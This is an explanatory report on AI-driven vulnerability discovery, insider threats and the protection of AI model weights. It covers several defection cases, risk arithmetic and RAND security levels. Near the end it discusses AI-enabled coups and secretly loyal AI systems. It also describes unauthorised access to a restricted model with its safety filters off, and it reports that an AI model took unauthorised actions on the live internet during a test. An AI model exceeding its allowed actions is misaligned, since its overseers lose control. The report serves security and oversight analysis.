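Break-ins took longer to appear. Two days after the release, botnet operators were trying to use the PHP flaws, but nobody had confirmed a successful compromise (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). By October 25, CrowdSec had seen 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests, with a steady 130 or so new ones a day. It found no mass exploitation, because no public exploit worked reliably on a default installation.

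By the end of the month, Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, had confirmed attacks through the PHP flaws on its customers' firewalls, according to *The Hacker News' Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces (2026)*. The attackers targeted management pages that the owners had left open to the internet. Saxe lists this basic mistake among the ways into most networks, and closing those pages would have helped even without a patch.

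The volunteers behind Alpine Linux, an operating system, rebuilt their GitLab server after someone attacked it through the first of the two GitLab flaws. They had upgraded GitLab, but the underlying problem, in the programming language Ruby, remained open, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). That headline describes an attempt, while Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, writes that hackers exploited the flaw. Patching statistics can mislead in cases like this, since a survey could easily have counted the server as repaired.

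Other major incidents that month have no established connection to these flaws or to AI. Thieves may have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A ransomware group got into more than 40 shipping companies and port authorities through their IT supplier, and it had listed all of them as victims by October 12, more than a week before the PHP flaws became public (Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*). Counting these incidents as AI harms would greatly overstate the harm that the evidence links to AI in October.

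Defenders were also lucky. Sanabria points out that the PHP flaws were very hard to exploit, and that Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working exploits but did not release them. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, or a careless researcher had released an exploit, the same delays in installation could have done far more damage.

#### How Nathan Lambert changed position

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects blog, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. Attacks would have increased as existing trends sped up, without a sudden leap. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. Lambert thought the warnings of disaster were testable and would turn out to be wrong.

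In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (October 30), Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. But Lambert still expects people to muddle through, and notes that an exploit is only one of several steps in doing harm.

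The October episode is weak evidence about Lambert's original claim, because defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models and the claim is about what criminals do with open-weight ones. But it gives a reason to doubt that an open-weight Mythos would have been harmless in April. The PHP team had not yet made its stalled repair a priority by then, and criminals with such a model might have had a working exploit months before anyone treated the repair as urgent.

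### Signs that defenders are gaining or losing

The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor sign of progress, because it rises whether defenders are cleaning up old software or attackers are getting better tools. These signs are more informative:

| What to measure | Defenders are gaining if | Defenders are losing if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious flaws reported but not repaired | The backlog shrinks | The backlog grows faster than repairs |
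| Time until most affected systems have the fix | It falls, including in small organisations | It stays at several months |
| Date of the first attack | It comes after most users have updated | It comes before the fix |
| New flaws that a better model finds in the same software | They become rare | Each new model finds hundreds more |
| Confirmed break-ins and losses | They stay level while attempts increase | They rise along with attempts |

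Anyone funding or running an access programme should ask for the first of these figures. A programme that reports only discoveries may be giving maintainers problems they cannot deal with.

The public can already follow the second sign for PHP. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* shows daily how many internet services have moved to a fixed version, by country and by branch of PHP. Such trackers can mislead, because the number of vulnerable machines may fall when owners have retired them rather than repaired them, and a version number does not prove that a repair is complete.

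PHP did badly on the first-attack sign, because an attacker tried to exploit the flaw four days before the fix. *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco and Openwave products that already had patches. More attacks before a fix exists would mean that defenders need to find and repair flaws sooner, or keep secrets better. If attacks on flaws with existing patches increase instead, the problem is installation, which giving researchers a stronger model won't solve. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already sets short deadlines for government bodies, but most private companies have none. In September, CISA gave government bodies three days to fix an earlier GitLab flaw, according to *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

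Defenders can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing independent searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, each team has found about half of the total, which is therefore about 200. The teams have found 150 between them, so roughly 50 remain. If only 5 are the same, the total is about 2,000 and roughly 1,800 remain. Two teams using similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so the comparison works best between different models or between a model and human experts.

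## Insiders who changed sides: the cases and the odds

Until most users have installed a fix, everyone who worked on it knows something an attacker would pay for. Details of the PHP flaws got out early, at least partly by mistake, but other insiders have sold such secrets.

| Insider | Access | Likely motive | Time to detection | Known damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peter Williams, exploit developer's general manager | All of the company's hacking tools | Money | 30 months until the FBI found a leak, 40 until it confronted Williams | $35 million loss to the employer |
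| Three ransomware responders and negotiators | Clients' insurance limits and bargaining positions | Money | Not public | Part of $75 million in ransoms, plus $1.2 million from another victim |
| Bruce Ivins, biodefence scientist (accused, never tried) | Anthrax spores | Professional pressure, according to the FBI | Over 8 years until the FBI closed the case | 5 deaths, 17 other infections |
| Contractor for Anthropic | A login that helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview | Curiosity, according to the group | 2 weeks | None known |

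### The executive who oversaw the leak inquiry

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops tools for breaking into phones and other devices, which it sells to the US government and close allies. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became its general manager in October 2024. By then he had been selling its tools to a Russian broker for two and a half years.

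Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes how Williams did it. Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no connection to the internet, but he had "super user" access, which let him see all the code and all the activity logs. He copied the code onto a portable device. In April 2022 he wrote under a false name to Operation Zero, a company known to sell exploits to the Russian government. It agreed to pay $240,000 for the first tool, with more to come once it had confirmed that the exploit worked. Williams would also earn money for updates, such as a way round a patch if the software's maker fixed the flaw, so the broker had a good reason to want him to keep his job.

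The contracts for eight tools were worth over $4 million, and Williams collected about $1.3 million of that. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the employer's loss at $35 million, or about $27 for every dollar he received. The $35 million matches Williams's own estimate of the loss from just two of the tools, and it excludes losses to anyone whose device the buyers broke into.

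In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams oversaw the internal inquiry, and the company dismissed a developer who denied taking anything and said he had no access to the stolen Chrome exploits. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling code he had sold to the Russians. He sold an eighth tool in June 2025, days before meeting FBI agents about the thefts. The FBI confronted him with the evidence on August 6.

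Williams told the court that he had been suffering from depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors answered that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during those years and wanted a more luxurious life. Both accounts could be true, but paying him well evidently did not protect Trenchant. His lawyer said he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm.

### The negotiators who helped the gang

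Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of companies whose files the gangs had locked. From April 2023, the BlackCat gang paid him to reveal how much his own clients were prepared to pay, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* gives an example from that September. Martino told the gang that a hospitality company's insurer was approving only small amounts, advised it to keep refusing offers, and promised to pass on the maximum when he learned it. The company paid about $16.5 million. Five of his clients paid a total of $75.25 million. Some would probably have paid a large amount anyway, so the total overstates the damage Martino himself did.

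Martino also carried out attacks with Kevin Martin, who joined DigitalMint after the scheme had begun, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked for the incident response firm Sygnia. Goldberg broke into the victims' networks, Martin stole and encrypted the data, and Martino negotiated and laundered the money. They gave BlackCat's administrators 20% of what they extorted. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which would have left each man with roughly $320,000. Martino got 70 months in prison and the others 48 months each.

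Prosecutors did not allege that DigitalMint knew about the crimes. But they argued that the crimes make victims less willing to hire any experts, which would hurt honest responders too.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. He had died of an overdose in July 2008, so the case never went to trial.

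Investigators noted that Ivins often worked alone in the laboratory late at night. They also said he was one of very few researchers able to make such pure spores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. They suggested his motive was intense personal and professional pressure. He had spent a 20-year career on the anthrax vaccine, and the programme was in trouble.

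The scientific evidence is weaker than the government's conclusion suggests. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises a review that the FBI requested. The spores in the letters shared several mutations with those in RMR-1029, a flask at Ivins's laboratory. This is consistent with the flask being the original source, but the same mutations could have arisen separately, a possibility the FBI had not fully explored. If the flask was the source, someone would still have had to grow a new batch from its contents before posting the letters.

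In its review, the National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the sender needed. Preparing the spores could have taken from two or three days to several months. This weakens the argument that hardly anyone but Ivins could have done it. The reviewers did not examine ordinary police evidence, such as emails and working hours, and took no position on guilt.

The case should count as only a probable or possible defection in estimates of how often insiders defect. It is better evidence of how hard it can be to trace an attack to an insider. The FBI spent 600,000 hours investigating it, or about 300 years of full-time work, and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses.

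Investigators also had to rely on the laboratories under suspicion to supply samples of their own anthrax. The government accused Ivins of submitting a misleading sample, although the reviewers found the genetic evidence for this weaker than the government had stated. Williams had a similar opportunity to mislead investigators at Trenchant. Investigating the loss of a dangerous tool requires expertise that is often held by people who could have taken it.

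### The contractor and the restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and outsiders in a private Discord group that looks for unreleased AI models were using it the same day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other model addresses. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had access to some of Anthropic's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that information leaked from Mercor, an AI training company, helped them guess the address.

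Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks later, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. The group still had access at that point. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. An anonymous member told Bloomberg they were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. Most of this account comes from the group's own members, though nobody has linked them to an attack.

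David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China must have done so already. The group had a contractor's help, so its success doesn't prove that China got in too. But a foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, and it would not demonstrate its access to a journalist.

### Where the Coruna exploits went

The public rarely learns what happens to hacking tools after they leave their intended owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) is an exception. Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that could take over an iPhone when its owner visited a web page. It worked on versions of Apple's iOS software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google saw three groups use it in 2025:

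| When Google saw it | Who used it | Against whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | A few chosen targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who opened one of many fake finance websites |

The criminals' version searched phones for bank details and the passwords to cryptocurrency wallets. The criminals also carelessly left a test version online that let Google read the developers' own names for the exploits.

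In January 2024, Apple fixed the flaw that gave Coruna its initial entry into the newest of these phones, more than a year before Google caught anyone using the kit. So most of the victims Google describes probably hadn't updated their phones. A stolen exploit can stay valuable long after the flaw stops being a zero-day, because many people install fixes late.

Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits. It names neither Trenchant nor Williams. Journalists reported a link to Trenchant. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. The post also quotes Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify, who told WIRED that the code resembled other tools publicly attributed to the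 US government. Schneier on Security infers that a Trenchant employee sold the kit to the Russians.

This is plausible. The dates fit, and according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. But prosecutors have never said publicly what Williams's eight tools were. Coruna could also have leaked through a legitimate customer, or someone could have captured the exploits while they were being used and copied them. Coruna is good evidence that spies' tools can reach ordinary criminals within a year, but much weaker evidence about the harm Williams did.

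### Ways of defecting

#### Sale

Money was the obvious motive for Williams and the ransomware responders. An exploit is easy to sell because the buyer can test it instead of trusting the seller. The buyer also doesn't need to find a willing insider. In September 2023 Operation Zero publicly raised its prices for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million, and two months later Williams agreed to sell it a tool for $2 million. He had made his first sale long before the announcement, so it didn't cause him to start selling, though it may have encouraged him.

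The US government now punishes buyers as well as sellers. In February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner under a law against the theft of American trade secrets, the first time it had used that law, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sanctions make it harder for the broker to do business outside Russia, but they probably matter less to a customer such as the Russian state.

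#### Ideology

Most of the known Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, acted out of political conviction. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, was a committed communist. Ted Hall approached the Soviets himself at 19 and later said he had not wanted one country to have a monopoly on the bomb.

The Soviets got the design of the plutonium bomb from two spies. Having two sources made them more confident that the design was real and not an American trick. They could not check this as easily as a broker can check an exploit. They tested their first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. The historian David Holloway thinks they would have needed another two or three years without the spies. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spies saved them much time, because the Soviets checked everything so laboriously. If Holloway is right, a handful of insiders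 cut the American head start by about a third.

An AI company might employ people with strong loyalties to another country, or people who believe that software should be open to all. Very few would act on those loyalties or beliefs, and those who did would not need anyone to pay them.

#### Coercion and grievance

A government can threaten an insider's relatives, or order its citizens abroad to help. None of the four cases is known to have involved such pressure. Screening for it is difficult because the insider may be honest until the pressure begins. A defection that starts for one reason can also continue for another. Soviet intelligence liked to pay even its ideological spies, since a spy who had taken money found it harder to stop or confess.

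Employers who exclude everyone from certain countries risk making enemies of the people they suspect. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build China's missiles. The developer Trenchant dismissed had similar cause for resentment, though there is no sign that he acted on it.

#### Carelessness

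Carelessness falls short of defection because the insider does not mean to work against the purpose of the access. Calif made this kind of mistake when it published its PHP attack video early. The contractor in the Mythos case falls between the two, having shared access deliberately but apparently without meaning to hurt anyone. A leaked secret is equally useful to an attacker whatever the insider's reason for letting it out.

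#### Disclosure on principle

Some insiders disclose a secret because they think the public is better off knowing it, and they may be right. An employee who reveals that a company hid a failed safety test could be serving the purpose of the access better than the employer is. But someone who posts a working exploit to prove the same point gives attackers a tool, and could usually have made the point without it. Even a careful insider can mistake one kind of disclosure for the other, and the more people hold the secret, the more likely one of them will.

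### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each publish a finding without the others' consent, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publishing would do more good than harm. The finding comes out if any one of them thinks it would, so the result depends on the person most optimistic about publishing, who has often made the largest mistake.

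Suppose publishing a finding would do one unit of net harm, and each person's estimate of the effect has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. If five people know the finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten people, it is 82%.

If the five had to follow a majority vote, the chance of a wrong publication would fall to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that people, before acting alone, compare their reasons with those of others who have the same information, or give weight to those others' silence.

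The argument applies equally to people of excellent character, so a background check doesn't address the problem even if it keeps out every thief. But the argument depends on people's errors being independent. Employees of one company may all be too ready to believe that its secrets deserve protection, in which case a lone dissenter could be the only person who is right. Bostrom and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh the case for conformity. Secrecy also tends to outlast the reasons for it, so it is risky to let only the people who already keep a secret decide whether to disclose it.

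### How often insiders defect

The best-known count of American spies is Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department. It covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, about three a year. Roughly four million Americans have held security clearances in recent years, which works out to about one known case a year for every 1.3 million cleared people.

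This is a crude estimate, partly because the number of cleared people has varied. Some of the 209 had no clearance, which makes the rate too high, but the study could count only people who were caught, which makes it too low. Most cleared people never see anything a foreign government would pay much for, so the rate among those who do is probably higher.

The Manhattan Project held extremely valuable secrets, and many of its best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. Yet fewer than one in 1,000 of its employees were known Soviet spies, which over about four years is at most one in 4,000 a year.

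A round rate of one in 10,000 a year lies between these two figures. It looks far too high for ordinary cleared staff, since it would mean 400 new spies a year among four million people, with about 130 undetected for every one in Herbig's count. It seems a reasonable assumption for a small group of people holding exploits they could sell for millions.

For careless or curious sharing, one in 10,000 is almost certainly too low. Lindner thinks thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview through the first partner companies. If there were 5,000 of them and each had a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a year, there would be only about a 0.14% chance of any misuse on the first day. Misuse on the first day is much easier to explain if the true rate was many times higher. (The login belonged to a contractor rather than a partner, so a count of the partners' staff would have missed that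 person altogether.)

### The chance of at least one defector

Suppose each insider has a chance *p* of defecting in a given year. The chance that a particular insider stays loyal is 1 − p. If the insiders' decisions are independent, the chance that all *n* of them stay loyal is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one defects is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1 in 10,000, the chance is 9.5% for 1,000 insiders and 63% for 10,000.

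| Insiders | p = 1 in 1.3 million | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.008% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 39% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The choice of *p* matters more than anything else in the table. The risk from 5,000 users is almost negligible if they defect as rarely as ordinary cleared Americans, but if one in 1,000 defects, it makes sense to plan for a defection this year.

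Keeping insiders for longer raises the risk of a defection just as adding more of them does. If each insider has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting in a given year, a group of 1,000 who keep their access for five years has the same 39% chance of producing a defector as 5,000 who keep it for one. At that rate, a company could admit at most 512 people if it wanted to hold the chance of a defection below 5% a year. That limit might be sensible for a list of unrepaired flaws in power grids, but for a malware analysis tool it would shut out far too many honest defenders.

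If each of 10,000 insiders has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting in a given year, the average is one defector a year. But there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so a year without an incident is weak evidence for or against the estimate.

#### Defectors who influence each other

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but two of the three ransomware responders were colleagues at DigitalMint, and several of the Manhattan Project's spies had help from relatives. A war, a round of dismissals or a scandal at an AI company could also change many insiders' minds at once.

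Suppose *p* still averages one in 10,000, but nobody defects in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year each person has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting. With 10,000 insiders, the average yearly chance of at least one defector falls from 63% to 10%, but about ten people defect in the bad year. A company that has prepared for one defector might cope badly with ten, especially if they cooperate or if one of them is supposed to be watching the others.

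#### Recruitment

A foreign intelligence service seeks out insiders who have wide access and a weakness it can use, such as debts or relatives within its reach. The people with the most to give away may therefore have the highest *p*, and an average over all users will hide this.

A recruiter risks being reported each time they approach an insider. Suppose 1% of insiders would accept an offer, 20% would report it and the rest would refuse. A recruiter who tries one person after another then has about a 5% chance of success before someone reports them. If only 2% would report the offer, the chance rises to 33%. A published price list like Operation Zero's avoids this risk because the insider makes first contact.

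#### Defectors nobody has caught

Every known rate leaves out the insiders who were never found. This undercount is largest for new programmes. The FBI did not learn that Trenchant's tools had leaked until 30 months after Williams first contacted the broker. If someone with access to Mythos Preview had begun selling its findings on the day Project Glasswing started, and took as long to detect, the first warning would come in October 2028.

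## Limiting what an insider can take or do

Before granting access, a company should ask what a defector would still have the day after losing it.

| Privileged thing | What the company can still stop | What the defector keeps | When that loses its value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login to a hosted model | All further use | Answers already received | Depends on the answers |
| Computing power | Further runs | Results already produced | Depends on the results |
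| Copied weights | Nothing | The whole model, with safeguards that a skilled person can remove | When an open-weight model matches it |
| Exploits and lists of unrepaired flaws | Nothing | Every item copied | When users install the fixes |
| Know-how, such as a better training method | Nothing | Whatever the person remembers | When rivals work it out |
| A way to strengthen a pathogen | Nothing | The method | When a countermeasure exists, which may be never |

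If open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed models, as recent tests suggest for hacking, a criminal who steals a closed model's weights gets about six months ahead of other criminals. A stolen list of flaws becomes less useful as the flaws are fixed, so a company that knows which ones leaked can fix those first. Otherwise, it has to treat its whole list as stolen. Other defenders also need to know when weights are stolen, because the theft ends their head start. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a US law that would count such a theft as a "critical safety incident".

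An episode in April shows that quick revocation can still come too late to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. (This may be the same episode as the Discord group's.) For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned only from an outside tip, when the two weeks were almost over.

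### Dividing knowledge and sharing approval

A company can limit its losses by giving each insider only part of a secret. Suppose 1,000 insiders are working on 1,000 unrepaired flaws. If everyone can see the whole list, one defector can sell all of them, but if the company splits the list evenly among 20 teams, a defector can sell only 50. Someone is just as likely to defect, but the expected loss falls by 95%.

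*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this division of knowledge as the central safeguard for know-how. Weights are a file that a company can lock up, but a better training method may be spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an insider can pass it on in a short conversation.

Even when the work is divided, someone has to see how the parts fit together, and that person can take everything, as Williams could at Trenchant. Dividing the work can also slow repairs. In the PHP case, Calif and OpenAI traced their reports to the same cause. Teams that could not see each other's work might have written two separate fixes.

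A company can also require two people to approve anything dangerous, such as copying weights to a new machine. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of being disloyal, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is one in 100 million. In practice, the protection is weaker because colleagues can conspire, as two of the ransomware responders did, and busy people approve requests without reading them.

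Even a careless approver helps against a thief who has to ask repeatedly. Williams sold eight tools. If a second person had had a 20% chance of questioning each copy, there is an 83% chance that at least one would have been questioned. But the first copy would still have had an 80% chance of going unquestioned, and someone stealing a model needs only one copy. The approver must also be someone the requester can't fire, which would have been hard to arrange for Trenchant's general manager.

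### Limits on copying

The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model. The report recommends that even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. For stronger protection, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

Limiting how much data can leave the hardware each day protects model weights much better than it protects findings, because leading models are very large. If a model fills two terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to remove it. Notes on 1,000 flaws, at 10 kilobytes each, total only 10 megabytes and would get out in about a minute and a half at the same rate.

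Some of the experts thought these limits extremely useful and easy to apply without hindering legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts largely agreed that confidential computing, in which chips keep the weights encrypted even while running the model, was promising. In 2024, RAND considered the technology not yet ready for everyday use.

Stolen weights would be less useful if they ran only on approved hardware. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard for locking weights in this way. If it worked, stealing the file would be more like stealing a login that the owner can cancel. But OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

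### Logs and background checks

Logs are better for working out what a defector took than for stopping the theft as it happens. Suppose 1,000 insiders each take 100 recorded actions on each of 250 working days, and software flags one action in 10,000 as suspicious. Someone has to check 2,500 alarms a year. If one insider in 10,000 defects each year, this group will have one defector every ten years on average, or one for every 25,000 alarms. Reviewers who find nothing wrong thousands of times in a row may stop looking carefully.

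AI could take over much of this checking. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that by January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. But the people under suspicion must not control the records. Williams could see all of Trenchant's activity logs, so he knew what investigators would find there.

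Background checks mostly concern the past. Williams had worked for an intelligence agency and had presumably passed strict checks. No check can show the debts an employee will run up next year, or that a foreign government will threaten a relative. Repeating the checks helps a little, and making bribes easy to report may help more. For its higher security levels, RAND also recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity.

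### Where AI companies stand on RAND's scale

RAND grades security by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, two-step login |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, records of sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that resists copying, an insider-threat programme |
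| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, protected logs |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND first accounts for insiders at security level 3, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who have stolen an employee's login or laptop.

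Some of the experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to "the low tens", while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. If one insider in 10,000 defects each year, the chance of at least one defection in a year is 0.3% with 30 people and 9.5% with 1,000. A company could get much of the benefit of the smaller number by letting most of the 1,000 use the model without being able to copy it.

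*Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in mid-2026 that leading AI companies were at roughly level 3. It credited Anthropic with some measures closer to level 4, including limits on outgoing data. Level 3 may overstate their protection against insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A year later, its contractors could access a restricted model for weeks. Outsiders can't easily check the rating, because Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

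In 2024 RAND considered security level 5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 measures meant to achieve that level by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic plans to strengthen its internal systems broadly by July 2027. It also thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If these dates are right, there will be models well worth stealing at least a year before companies can reliably stop states from stealing them.

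### What strict security costs safety research

A safety researcher whose experiments each take a day, and depend on the previous experiment's result, can run about 20 a month. If each one needs an approval that takes another day, the researcher can run about 10. A company can avoid most of this delay by approving a whole type of experiment in advance, but it then has to trust the researcher to run only experiments of that type.

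Limits on copying particularly hinder researchers who study a model's internal states. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, recording them all takes 2 megabytes per token, or 200 gigabytes for a modest sample of 100,000 tokens. Copying out that sample would take 20 days under the 10-gigabyte daily limit that holds up a thief for 200 days. The researcher could instead analyse the data inside the protected network and take out only the results, if the network had the right tools and enough computing power.

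*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stricter security for internal models that are riskier than the company's best public one. This is less of a burden than protecting every model equally, but much of it would fall on safety researchers. The riskier models include those without safeguards and those that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and safety researchers use both all the time.

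Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection for know-how to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some researchers would leave rather than work that way, and those who stayed would have fewer colleagues to correct their mistakes.

Anthropic has built small copies of its working environment under extreme security to try to measure how much productivity would be lost. According to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic postponed the project in May to focus on more immediate security work, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built the prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done little on physical security. Its October update gives no figure for lost productivity.

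### Insiders whom ordinary safeguards miss

#### Leaders

Most safeguards rely on senior people watching junior ones. They can fail when the senior person is the thief, as at Trenchant, where he oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much larger version of this problem. If AI surpasses human experts in hacking, strategy and weapons design, and only a few executives or officials can use it, they could take over a country without the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse to help. They could also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them.

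Davidson and colleagues want security that is "robust against senior executives" and want developers to share advanced capabilities with several independent parties. These goals conflict with cutting access to the low tens of people, because the few who remain will probably include the leaders. A chief executive could also cite security to justify exclusive access.

The conflict is smaller if a company separates access to the model from access to its weights. It could let 30 people handle the weights, none of whom could copy them alone, and let thousands use the model through a monitored service, including outside auditors and public bodies. A thief would then have few people to bribe, and many people could notice if a leader misused the model.

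The danger Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI far more advanced than any that existed in 2025. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, so it helps if the leader doesn't control all of them. According to Anthropic, a trust meant to hold the company to its public mission has been able since April to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. The trust didn't request a review of the August report, as Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

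#### Suppliers

A customer may see its supplier as the insider. On September 25, 2026, a US appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

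Revocable access is a safeguard for Anthropic but a danger for the Pentagon, which can't have a model stop working during an operation. The Pentagon could run a fixed copy on its own machines, but then Anthropic could do nothing if the Pentagon broke their agreement. No technical measure removes this conflict. The two sides need a contract that specifies when Anthropic may withdraw or change the model, and someone they both trust to settle disputes.

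#### AI agents

AI agents now hold logins, read confidential files and run programs, so they can misuse access too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AI Security Institute test in July. The model was running with internet access and without its cyber safeguards.

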